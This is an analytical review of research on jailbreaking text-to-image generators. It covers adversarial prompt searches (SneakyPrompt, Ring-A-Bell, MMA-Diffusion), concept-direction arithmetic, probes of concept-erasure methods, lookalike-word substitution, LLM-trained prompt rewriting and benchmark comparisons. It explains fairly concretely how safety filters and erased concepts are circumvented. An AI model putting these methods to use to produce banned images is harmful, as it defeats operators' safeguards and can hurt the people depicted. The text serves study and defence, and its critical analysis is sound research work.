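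In the default version of SneakyPrompt, the local CLIP model only scores the pictures the target returns, and the target's own encoder processes every candidate prompt. The experiment therefore shows that one CLIP model can score pictures about as usefully as another, but it doesn't show that a string close to "cat" for one encoder is also close to "cat" for another.

A better test of that is a variant of the program in which Yang and colleagues selected candidates only by the distance between the text embeddings of the new and original prompts, before requesting any picture. The prompts still passed Stable Diffusion's checker 96% of the time, after about two queries, but the FID rose from 108 to 149. So closeness in text-embedding space carries over into the picture, though imperfectly. The control figures are identical to those in the experiment with a different encoder, which suggests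 that this variant also used a different one, but Yang and colleagues don't say so.

For DALL·E 2, the attackers had to use a stand-in encoder, and 57% of the searches succeeded. Some of the failures may be due to a mismatch between the stand-in and DALL·E 2's own encoder, or to a better filter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Existing is not the same as easy to find

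The premises imply that a substitute exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable number of queries. Yang and colleagues compared several search methods against Stable Diffusion's original checker. Choosing replacements at random took 1,094 queries on average, so very roughly one random attempt in a thousand succeeded. That success rate is impractical for a person typing prompts by hand, but not for a program. Reinforcement learning cut the average to under ten queries.

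More sophisticated methods were not always better. A greedy search, which picks each piece to bring the text's embedding as close as possible to the original, used far fewer queries than random choice but failed for 22% of the prompts. A method by Maus and colleagues, designed to make unfiltered models draw a given thing from meaningless words, found no successful prompt in 5,000 queries.

The success rate also depends heavily on the target. Three older programs that alter text to fool classifiers got past Stable Diffusion's checker for at least 93% of prompts, though they usually made the picture somewhat worse. Against DALL·E 2's filter, the same programs succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. SneakyPrompt needed an average of 24.5 queries on DALL·E 2, with a standard deviation of about 21, so some prompts took only a few attempts and others took dozens. A service can observe each attempt,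 and in 2023 it typically charged for each one.

### Random seeds blur the boundary

In the worked example, a given prompt either always produces a cat or never does. With random starting noise, a prompt may succeed only some of the time, which is why the re-use rates for the three image checkers for harmful content are only about 70%.

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) used a different search method and found the same pattern with a larger drop. Re-used prompts passed the word list 100% of the time but passed a text-and-image checker only about 50% of the time. DALL·E 2's re-use rate of 100% would fit a filter that checked the prompt, not the picture, although OpenAI had not disclosed how the filter worked.

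Part of the drop is a selection effect, because a search that stops at the first success will often stop on a picture that the prompt rarely produces. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three pictures was harmful, then made five new pictures from each successful prompt. With most of the older attack methods, only one or two of the five were harmful.

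Prompt checkers that rely on a language model can also be unpredictable, because the model may judge the same text differently between runs. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) submitted each successful prompt ten times. Most versions of the attack averaged a pass rate above 80%, and every prompt passed at least six times, so the checker's judgments varied only modestly in this test.

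Success against an image checker is much weaker evidence for the mismatch argument than success against a text filter, because image generation is random. Each query in a SneakyPrompt search changes both the words and the starting noise, so some of the 100% success rates may come from drawing many pictures until the checker misses one. The image classifier in the table missed 25% of the original harmful prompts without any substitution. If each prompt had a 25% chance of passing the checker with any given seed, at least one of 17 attempts with the original wording would succeed more than 99% of the time. That assumption is extreme, since the classifier probably misses some prompts nearly always and others almost never.

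Substitution can also achieve only so much against an image checker. When Yang and colleagues required the pictures to match the original prompt more closely, the re-use rate fell, because the checker recognised more of them. A checker that recognised cats as reliably as people do would catch them however the prompt was worded. Existing checkers fall short of that in different ways. *Mirage* (2026) notes that they use different representations and decision boundaries, so a picture that narrowly passes one may fail another.

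## Meanings as directions in text-embedding space

SneakyPrompt finds its substitutes by trial and error. Other methods first calculate a vector that represents a concept, then look for text that matches it. Much of this work targets concept removal, and the main example below is a model from which a developer has removed Van Gogh's painting style.

### From pairs of prompts to a direction

A concept direction is the average difference between the embeddings of paired prompts that differ in only one concept. Write f for the text encoder, pᵢ⁺ for a prompt that includes the concept and pᵢ⁻ for the same prompt without it. For N pairs, the direction is

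r = (1/N) · Σ [f(pᵢ⁺) − f(pᵢ⁻)].

For Van Gogh's style, Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions of landscapes and used each one twice, with and without a phrase naming the style. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers per token. With just two invented numbers per prompt, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | With the style | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a harbour" | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) |
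| "a wheat field" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |

The average difference is (0.1, 0.4). Suppose a new prompt, "a village street", has the embedding (0.6, 0.2). Adding half of the direction gives

(0.6, 0.2) + 0.5 · (0.1, 0.4) = (0.65, 0.40),

which stands for a village street with a moderate amount of Van Gogh. A larger multiple should give a stronger style. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, report that they could control how strongly a concept appeared in the picture by changing this multiplier.

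Each difference also reflects its own prompt, such as how the style phrase interacts with "harbour". Averaging the differences tends to cancel these effects and leave what the pairs have in common, which may be narrower than the concept's name suggests. Hsu and colleagues' pairs for violence at first dealt only with blood. When they added pairs about firearms and robbery, the resulting prompts triggered the violence classifier less often on nearly all the models, probably because the classifier detects blood more easily.

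The arithmetic assumes that a concept shifts every embedding in roughly the same way. The usual illustration is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, tested a related property of CLIP on four concepts, one of them Van Gogh's style. Prompts that named the concept or a close variant had a clearly higher cosine similarity with the concept's direction than prompts that named something else, with little overlap. They generated the prompts from fixed components, so the result may not hold for stranger text. (Researchers have found directions inside language models too, including one for refusing requests.)

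### A vector is not yet a word

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can pass the vector (0.65, 0.40) straight to the denoiser, but an online service normally accepts only text. An outside attacker can therefore use the vector only if some string has an embedding close to it, and no such string is guaranteed to exist.

Ring-A-Bell and Jailbreaking Prompt Attack both search for such strings by adding a multiple of the concept direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then looking for text whose embedding lies near the result. Both need only a text encoder during the search. Ring-A-Bell produces a new prompt, while Jailbreaking Prompt Attack keeps the original and adds tokens, which helps preserve the rest of the scene.

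These searches tend to find unnatural text. Almost no sequences of tokens are sentences, and the search scores candidates by their closeness to the target vector, not by grammar, so it would produce readable text only by chance. The target is also a sum of vectors, and there may be no ordinary sentence with that embedding. Ma and colleagues say that the tokens they find typically look like noise, which a prompt checker could detect.

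### What Ring-A-Bell found

Hsu and colleagues tested their prompts on Stable Diffusion with several kinds of concept removal. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the denoiser so that a concept's name pushes the picture away from that concept. Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not also retrain some of the weights. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (run at three strengths) steer each denoising step away from the concept without changing the weights.

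They took 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and made one picture from each, with a fixed seed. The table gives the percentage of pictures that automatic classifiers judged to contain the prohibited content, with no image checker in place.

| Removal method | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
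| None | 53 | 94 | 60 | 96 |
| ESD | 13 | 36 | 42 | 54 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 2 | 42 | 16 | 19 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13 | 61 | 21 | 50 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 31 | 92 | 34 | 76 |
| Negative prompts | 4 | 35 | 28 | 80 |
| Concept Ablation | 59 | 89 | 62 | 98 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 38 | 68 | 50 | 80 |

The rate rose for every method and both concepts, but it also rose for the model with no removal. Ring-A-Bell's prompts express the concept more strongly than the originals did, so part of each increase does not come from recovering a removed concept. One way to adjust for this is to divide each rate by the unprotected model's rate. For nudity, this ratio rose from 24% with the original prompts to 38% with Ring-A-Bell's for ESD, and from 4% to 45% for Safe Latent Diffusion at maximum strength. For violence, ESD's ratio fell from 70% to 56%. By this measure,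 ESD was no less effective against Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts than against the original ones, which it had not suppressed very well.

The rows for Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not are weak evidence of recovery because, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, neither method could effectively remove nudity or violence in the first place. Concept Ablation even produced more nudity from the original prompts than the unprotected model did.

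Success rates also depend on the number of tries. With one version of each prompt, the rates for ESD were 36% for nudity and 54% for violence. When Hsu and colleagues made three versions of each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 56% and 86%. Adding Stable Diffusion's original image checker to ESD cut the single-version rate to 9% for nudity, but only to 49% for violence.

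Using a concept direction seems to matter. Hsu and colleagues adapted Zhuang and colleagues' method for the same purpose, and it left most rates close to those of the original prompts.

The prompts did less well on commercial services. The search often chose words that filters look for, so Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and the video company Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the prompts until Hsu and colleagues edited the wording by hand. A prompt that brings back a removed concept may therefore still be caught by a word filter.

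Van Gogh's style is a better example of recovery because the removal had worked. Models edited with ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not no longer produced the style from plain prompts, but Ring-A-Bell's prompts brought it back in all three. Hsu and colleagues show only example pictures and give no success rate, so it is unclear how common such recovery is.

### Was the concept hidden or deleted?

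One interpretation of such results is that concept removal only hides a concept. On this view, a model that had really lost Van Gogh's style could not produce it from any input, so if some input brings the style back, the weights must still contain it.

This argument works only if the input did not supply the style. A prompt can describe swirling brushstrokes, thick paint and a blue and yellow night sky. A model that no longer connected these with Van Gogh might still combine them into something that a classifier or a person would accept as his style. In one sense such a model still contains the style, but only as separate parts, which a developer couldn't remove without damaging many other pictures.

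Ma and colleagues claim that removed concepts continue to exist in the text-embedding space. This is true but is little help in judging removal, because they assume a frozen text encoder, whose vectors for Van Gogh don't change when a developer modifies the denoiser. The disputed question is whether the denoiser can still turn those vectors into Van Gogh's style.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) look for hidden concepts by training the model further. They study ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name leads to something else. In one test, they train on pictures of the erased concept using DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few images. They report that erased concepts often return in good visual quality after a little training, and conclude that the two methods suppress concepts without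 eliminating them.

However, people use DreamBooth to teach models subjects they have never seen, so a concept that returns after this training might have remained in the model or been learned anew. Teaching a comparable concept to a model that had never learned it would help to tell these apart, because a hidden concept should return faster than a new one can be learned. Liu and Zhang's other test reverses the sign in ESD's training, so that the concept's name pushes the picture towards the concept again. As they write the formula, the training target seems to come from the model before erasure, in which case the erased model would be trained on the original model's output.

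They also offer the proposition that a concept has not been "genuinely removed" if small changes to the weights and the prompt can bring it back. They give no independent definition of genuine removal, so I would treat the proposition as closer to a definition than to evidence. The definition may still be useful for open models, which anyone can retrain, but users of a closed service can change only the prompt.

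### Probing seven removal methods

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways concept removal could work. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but could still draw it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the prompt, and tends to draw a closely related concept instead.

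They removed ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to bring them back in several ways. Besides UCE and two versions of ESD (ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, ESD-u the denoiser more broadly), they tested four other methods:

- RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the concept back and removes those too.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model against them.
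- Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original's weights the opposite way.
- Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which covers unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised vector | Adversarial prompt | Head start | Unrelated concepts |
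|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

The optimised vector comes from textual inversion, which uses example pictures to find an embedding that makes the model draw their subject. For UCE, such a vector brought the concept back in 71% of pictures, while an adversarial prompt did so in 27%. For RECE, the figures were 58% and 7%. At least with these search methods, an attacker who can only type text is therefore much less likely to bring the concept back than one who can supply a vector.

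Textual inversion has the same weakness as DreamBooth, because the model could be learning the concept from the example pictures. But if the pictures were enough on their own, textual inversion should also have worked on the model trained with gradient ascent, where the rate stayed at 0.6%. This is some evidence that UCE and ESD-x did not fully remove the concept. The evidence would be stronger if gradient ascent had done less general damage to the model.

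In the head-start test, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. Those early steps may already have fixed the concept's outline. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, STEREO's rate rose from 3% to 21%. In another test, the models filled in a missing part of a picture. The Task Vector model produced a recognisable *Starry Night*, but it could have copied the style from the visible part of the painting.

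One probe avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise after each denoising step, which gives the model no information about the concept. The erased concept appeared in 31% of cases for ESD-x, 28% for ESD-u and 22% for UCE, far more often than with the plain prompt. But they ran the probe several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. They tried seven noise levels. If that meant seven pictures per case, a model with a 3.6% chance of drawing the concept each time would do so at least once with probability

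1 − (1 − 0.036)⁷ ≈ 0.23.

Repetition alone could therefore explain most of the result for ESD-x. The same calculation gives 27% for UCE, more than the probe found, but only 7% for ESD-u. The added noise clearly seems to have had an effect only for ESD-u.

None of the seven methods combined strong resistance to attack with little damage to unrelated concepts. The most resistant, STEREO and gradient ascent, did the most damage. Models treated with either one drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time, compared with 70% to 75% for models treated with UCE, RECE or either version of ESD.

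Xiong and colleagues ran a simpler test without adversarial search. They erased each of ten everyday objects in turn, then prompted the model with the object's name and with paraphrases written by ChatGPT. After Concept Ablation had removed cats, the model drew none when asked for a cat by name, but drew one for 42% of the paraphrases. Averaged over the ten objects, Concept Ablation failed on 3% of plain prompts and 48% of paraphrases. Two methods from 2024, MACE and Receler, failed on only 14% and 10% of paraphrases. The results suggest that concept erasure often does little more than stop the model from responding to the object's name.

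Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a newer removal method, describes a fundamental vulnerability in current approaches. It compares an erased model's noise predictions for the concept's plain name and for an adversarial prompt. A large distance between the two predictions would suggest that the training changed the model's response to the name but not to the adversarial prompt.

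### Subtracting the concept before drawing

If adding a direction to a text embedding introduces a concept, subtracting that direction should remove the concept. Xiong and colleagues use this as a defence in Semantic Surgery, which edits the text embedding before the first denoising step and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

They define the direction more simply than Ring-A-Bell does, as the embedding of the concept's name minus the embedding of an empty prompt. Call it Δ, and let e be the embedding of the user's prompt. The system estimates how far the concept is present from the cosine similarity α between e and Δ:

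ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/γ))

If ρ is at least 0.5, the system replaces e with

e′ = e − ρΔ.

Otherwise it leaves the prompt unchanged. The threshold β depends on the task, and γ sets how sharply ρ rises around β. Xiong and colleagues use γ = 0.02, so a similarity 0.04 above the threshold gives ρ = 0.88, and one 0.04 below it gives ρ = 0.12.

In the earlier example, the village street with some Van Gogh had the embedding (0.65, 0.40). Subtracting half of (0.1, 0.4) restores the original (0.6, 0.2), while subtracting all of it gives (0.55, 0.00), which removes more of the style than was there. The curve is so steep that ρ is close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, so the method usually subtracts almost none of the vector or almost all of it. A prompt with only a hint of the style may therefore lose too much.

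Semantic Surgery changes every token's vector, because deleting only the vector for "cat" would leave traces of the cat in the vector for "sofa". To remove several concepts at once, it builds one direction from a combined phrase such as "dog, cat", because subtracting a separate direction for each would remove their shared features twice. In one example, a request for a dog and a cat playing together produced children playing.

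Even an embedding free of the banned concept can produce a picture that contains it. With trees erased, the prompt "a road" still produced trees, because the denoiser associates roads with trees. Xiong and colleagues therefore add an optional step: a detector checks the finished picture and, if it finds the concept, the system generates the picture again with a stronger subtraction.

In the test with ten objects, Semantic Surgery with this step failed on 1.5% of plain prompts and 2% of paraphrases. Without it, the failure rates were 4% and 6.4%, and the rate on paraphrases was still lower than for MACE or Receler. The full system drew the other objects correctly 86% of the time, close to the unmodified model's 87%. When 100 artists were erased, it greatly reduced the similarity between the pictures and the artists' names, and hardly changed the results for 100 artists it was supposed to keep.

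The headline result for nudity needs more caution. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, the number of exposed body parts that the detector found fell from 751 with the original model to 1. But the same detector, NudeNet, both triggered the second drawing and counted the failures, so a picture that it missed the first time would also be missing from the count. Without the feedback step the number was 47, much the same as ESD-u's 55. (For the ten objects, a separate detector did the scoring.)

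Xiong and colleagues also tested Semantic Surgery on 380 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, this time without the feedback step. About 1% succeeded, compared with 4% against MACE, 4% against Receler and 79% against Safe Latent Diffusion. Semantic Surgery is particularly well placed to stop this attack, because Ring-A-Bell searches for text that lies far along a concept direction, and Semantic Surgery measures how far along a similar direction the text lies. A harder test would use prompts chosen to produce the concept while keeping the estimate ρ low.

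They ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack with access to the model, and none of its attempts succeeded. They argue that the attacker's goals are contradictory, because the concept has to stay in the picture while being removed from the embedding. The example of the road and the trees shows that these goals are not always contradictory. They also observed that the attack kept producing high values of ρ, so it apparently did not find a way around the estimate. But a curve as steep as theirs is almost flat away from the threshold, which gives a gradient-based search little to follow. The search may have got stuck, so its failure does not show that no successful attack exists.

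The method adds about 0.1 seconds to a 3-second generation, or about one second on average with feedback on the I2P prompts. Xiong and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they expect it to work less well with encoders that lack this roughly linear structure, or for concepts as vague as a feeling of nostalgia. Feedback also depends on the detector, which sometimes mistook trucks for cars, so the system altered pictures of trucks when it was supposed to remove cars. Because the weights still contain the concept, anyone who runs an open model can skip the subtraction.

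## Substitutes in ordinary language

Ring-A-Bell and similar search methods tend to produce text that nobody would write. A user can also get a banned picture with an ordinary phrase, which is harder to filter because other people type the same phrase for harmless reasons.

### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose an operator bans pictures of snow. A phrase can stand in for "snow" if it has the same dictionary meaning, lies nearby in text-embedding space, describes something that looks the same in a picture, or appears in a scene whose other details imply snow. The table gives an example of each and the expected results from three kinds of checker, inferred from how the checkers work rather than measured.

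| Stand-in for "snow" | What it relies on | Word list | Checker on text embeddings | Image checker for snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frozen flakes that fall from clouds" | dictionary meaning | passes | probably blocks | blocks |
| an invented string that the encoder places near "snow" | nearby embedding | passes | blocks if the string is within its threshold | blocks |
| "fine white salt spread over a model village" | appearance | passes | probably passes | blocks if the salt looks like snow |
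| "children pulling sledges uphill in January" | context | passes | could go either way | blocks |

These kinds of substitute overlap. Phrases with the same dictionary meaning usually have similar embeddings. Appearance may also affect the embedding, because CLIP was trained on images as well as text. It could place "salt" closer to "snow" than an encoder trained only on text would.

An invented string needs a nearby embedding in a particular network, so finding one normally takes a program. People can think of the other substitutes just from knowing what snow looks like or when people go sledging, and language models can too. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* uses three language-model agents to build prompts whose meaning comes from the context. One finds a metaphor, another finds a setting to match it, and the third writes the prompt.

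### Why appearance matters for pictures

A model village covered in salt can look exactly like one covered in snow, because a picture shows colours, shapes and textures but not the names of substances. A request can therefore be harmless, as can each word in it, and still produce a picture that looks just like a banned one. This kind of substitution rarely works with text. If a language model refuses to explain how to make artificial snow, a user who asks about salt instead gets an answer about salt, however similar the two look.

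Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, built an attack on this difference. For a banned word δ and a substitute θ, they require

Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1,

where P stands for how a thing looks to people, S for what the words mean, and Sim for a similarity of at most 1. "Salt" and "snow" roughly meet both conditions, while "blizzard" and "snow" fail the second because their meanings are too close. The formula describes the goal and is not part of the calculation. In practice, a language model proposes the substitutes.

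When first asked for words with a similar visual effect, GPT-4 gave words with similar spelling, as if replacing "snow" with "show", and the resulting picture was harmless. It gave words for things that look alike only after the instructions included an explanation of the idea and some examples.

A substitute such as "salt" may lie well outside the ball of prompts similar to "snow" in text-embedding space and still produce a snowy picture, because the denoiser can turn distant embeddings into similar images. An embedding checker might therefore miss "salt" even with a wider boundary around "snow".

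In *SurrogatePrompt*, Ba, Cheng and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that the generator represents a lookalike phrase and the banned word with similar embeddings. But when they tried to generate gory scenes on Midjourney, the plain word often produced pictures without gore. For one public figure, a classifier flagged 27% of the pictures made with the plain word, compared with 51% and 57% for two of the substitutes and 9% for a third. Similar embeddings alone make it hard to explain why two substitutes did so much better than the word itself.

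Huang and colleagues point out that adding the substitutes to a word list is impractical because it would also block harmless requests. An operator who banned "salt" to prevent pictures of snow would also block many requests for pictures of dinner tables.

A closer lookalike is no better at getting past an image checker. If the salt is indistinguishable from snow, a checker that receives only the picture must classify both the same way. Huang and colleagues did not design their attack for image checkers, arguing that prompt checkers are cheaper to run, more widely used and harder to get past.

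### From invented strings to fluent prompts

SneakyPrompt first used invented strings in 2023 and added ordinary English words later that year. Ba and colleagues, who tested Midjourney the same year, think it had probably relied on a word list before it adopted a moderation system that takes context into account. In their tests, a violent scene led to a warning when its subject was an unnamed woman and a ban when the subject was a politician. Midjourney flagged most of SneakyPrompt's published prompts, and the few that passed produced harmless pictures.

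Ba and colleagues replaced the sensitive part of each prompt with an ordinary phrase. They wrote some of the phrases themselves, asked ChatGPT for others, and took the rest from Midjourney's tool for describing images. They report that 88% of their prompts for scenes with weapons and 54% of those for gory scenes passed Midjourney's filter. The figure for gory scenes depends heavily on the mix of methods. All 12 handwritten prompts passed, as did 35 of the 40 from ChatGPT, but only 3 of the 40 from the description tool did.

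Two of the researchers then judged samples of the pictures, counting a picture as harmful only if its content was harmful and the person in it resembled the intended politician. About half of the weapon pictures met this standard, and under a third of the gory ones. The pictures came from a small selection of prompts, so the two sets of figures can't be multiplied to give an attack success rate. Ba and colleagues reported their results to Midjourney and Stability AI, and say that later versions of both companies' services greatly reduced the risk from these prompts.

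Huang and colleagues developed a faster method that uses only a language model to write prompts, without querying the image generator. It took 5.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 278 for SneakyPrompt. They tested it on six generators and report an average "attack success rate" of about 92%, but this too is a bypass rate, because they count every prompt that gets past the detector.

*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, first posted in March 2025, trains a language model to write the prompts, using a method called PromptTune. An ordinary language model first writes two versions of each prohibited request. PromptTune submits both to the protected generator and measures how well each picture matches the original request. Further training makes the model more likely to write text like the better version. The trained model can rewrite a new request in a single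 attempt.

Training, however, takes 132,000 requests to the target, because the attacker submits two versions of each of the 66,000 training prompts. This is feasible with an open model on the attacker's own computer, but a commercial service would probably notice that many requests.

*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) departs from the move towards fluent text and deliberately avoids using a language model to write prompts. Its program chooses tokens at random from a mixture of two probability distributions, one based on the prohibited prompt and the other on the same prompt without its flagged words. It then adjusts the mixture according to the target's responses. More weight on the prohibited prompt makes the pictures more explicit, but the text filter also blocks more of the prompts. The paper does not measure readability.

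They report success rates of 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 3.4% on DALL·E 3, with eight pictures per prompt. The 3.4% doesn't fit their definition of the success rate, which multiplies the share of prompts that pass the text filter by the share of those prompts that also produce a harmful picture that gets past the image filter. For DALL·E 3 these shares are 13.0% and 12.6%, and their product is 1.6%.

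### What readable text changes for a prompt checker

One way to detect gibberish is to measure its perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model assigns to token wᵢ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

Huang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts, 880 for SneakyPrompt's and 185 for their own. A filter that rejected everything above 1,000 would probably stop most of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and very few of Huang and colleagues'. *OrchJail* (2026), which attacks image generators that can call other tools, also found that prompts written by language models were more fluent than those of Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt. But a perplexity filter may also reject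 legitimate prompts, since many people write theirs as lists of keywords.

The tests in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* give a more direct comparison. The table shows bypass rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of 100 prompts. MMA-Diffusion is another attack that searches with a local text encoder.

| Filter | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | PromptTune, untrained | PromptTune, trained |
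|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 29 | 7 | 44 | 84 | 99 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 13 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| Classifier on image embeddings | 36 | 29 | 44 | 69 | 76 |

Prompts from both encoder-based attacks passed the text classifier less often than the original prompts did. The paper's explanation is that unreadable sentences are easy to detect. This explanation fits MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts passed the word list more often than the originals but nearly always failed the classifier. It is less convincing for Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts also did badly against the word list, which doesn't check readability. Ring-A-Bell's prompts probably contained listed words, as Hsu and colleagues had found when they tried the attack on commercial services.

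Fluent text alone was not enough. The text classifier still blocked three-quarters of the untrained model's rewrites, and the pass rate tripled only after the model had learned from the protected generator's responses. The untrained model's rewrites also did not help against MACE, a concept-removal method. They produced pictures that matched the original requests slightly less well than pictures from the unaltered prompts did.

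A language model can also serve as the checker. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 1,000 harmful prompts before and after rewriting, and it missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. Some of the additional misses may not be errors, because rewriting may have removed the prompt's harmful meaning. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* reports that more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also could not reliably recognise its prompts from the text.

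### Attacks that need no tools

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can get past safety filters with ordinary sentences, without using a program. They wrote five types of prompt, which either put the request in an innocent-looking setting or changed how it described the people, objects or actions in the scene.

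Their headline attack success rate of up to 74.47% comes from a single attack type, the one closest to word substitution, on Stable Diffusion (version 1.4 according to the text, 1.5 according to the table). The prompts came from I2P and concerned nudity and violence. An attack counted as successful if at least one of four pictures got past the safeguards and showed restricted content. With one picture per prompt, the rate was 54.95%.

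If every picture had an independent 55% chance of success, about 96% of the prompts would have succeeded at least once in four pictures. The actual rate was 74%, which suggests that some prompts worked nearly every time and others almost never.

Mustafa and colleagues are less clear about how they judged success. The 74.47% figure is for a classifier called Q16, one of three image checkers in the test. They describe these checkers both as safeguards that the pictures had to pass and as the way they measured success. A checker can't do both for the same picture, because any picture that passes has been classified as safe. They list their reliance on existing checkers and "qualitative inspection" as a limitation.

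They also tried the five types on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok, with 150 attempts per type on each system. Grok appears in the results but not in their list of tested systems. Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%, with the highest on Sora. Each system's best rate was between 69% and 74%. These rates are too close to rank the systems, because the margin of error with 150 attempts is about 7 percentage points either way. Four of the 20 rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150, so the scoring must have involved more than a simple count.

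Neither experiment includes the original prompts as a control, so the effect of the rewording is unknown. Some successes may also be pictures that the operator would have allowed. Several attack types use artistic or educational settings, and Mustafa and colleagues say that generators are often more permissive with art. Their results make it plausible that people without technical skills can get restricted pictures from current services, but 74% is a poor estimate of how often they succeed.

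### Where the fault lies

Two people might ask an image service that bans pictures of snow for a model village covered in fine white salt. One writes a cookery blog, and the other wants a picture of snow. Their prompts are identical, so a checker that receives only the prompt must treat them the same way. Mustafa and colleagues recommend moderation that can detect intent, but this prompt contains no sign of it. The user's earlier requests might show it, for example if the service had just refused five prompts for snow.

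Whether the picture breaks the rule depends on what the rule forbids. The picture of salt breaks a ban on anything that looks like snow, but it is acceptable under a ban that covers only depictions of snow, at least until somebody posts it as a photograph of a snowfall. Realistic intimate images of a real person cause harm through what viewers believe they are seeing, so an innocent description doesn't make them acceptable. It is less clear whether a ban on pictures of alcohol covers a picture of apple juice in a whisky glass.

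Once the operator has settled the rule, the fault depends on the kind of substitute:

- A prompt for "frozen flakes that fall from clouds" asks for snow in other words. Any careful reader would notice, so the prompt checker is at fault if it doesn't.
- An invented string tells a reader nothing, but few people would type one by accident. The prompt itself is some evidence of intent, unless the user copied it without knowing what it did.
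- With the salt, the prompt checker was right about the sentence and the generator drew what the user requested. If the rule covers lookalikes, only a check on the picture could have enforced it.
- With the sledges, the generator may have added snow that the user never wanted. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* describes its own results in similar terms, as sensitive images that come from the generator's interpretation of the prompt.

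Ba and colleagues blame the mismatch between the filter and the generator, since only the filter learns from examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Both can work as intended and the system can still produce a banned picture. On this view, the operator who combined them is responsible, whatever the user intended. The user's intent matters more when the operator decides whether to suspend an account, because the operator can withhold a picture without knowing why somebody asked for it.

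## How often the attacks succeed under a common test

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose their own filters, prompts and measure of success, so results are hard to compare across papers. In JailbreakDiffBench (ICCV 2025), Jin and colleagues ran five attacks against the same safeguards, and none succeeded with more than 8.25% of the prompts. In another comparison, from September 2026, one of the same attacks had a success rate as high as 94%. Much of this difference comes from how the two tests work.

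### The test

Jin and colleagues took 400 prompts from a larger, hand-labelled collection. They report using 50 from each category but list only seven categories, which would make 350. The list probably combines harassment and abuse, which the paper counts separately elsewhere. Eight categories would make 400, and this total fits the results, where every bypass and success rate is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, or one prompt in 400.

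Three of the attacks, SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, use a text encoder to search for adversarial text. The other two use a language model to rewrite the prompt. Perception-guided Jailbreak is the lookalike method by Huang and colleagues. DACA, the Divide-and-Conquer Attack from *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, describes the elements of a scene separately.

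Every adversarial prompt went through the same steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompt.
2. If the prompt passed, the generator drew a picture, and an image checker called Multihead Detector examined it.
3. GPT-4o judged whether a picture that had passed was harmful.
4. Five people also judged the picture and decided by majority vote.

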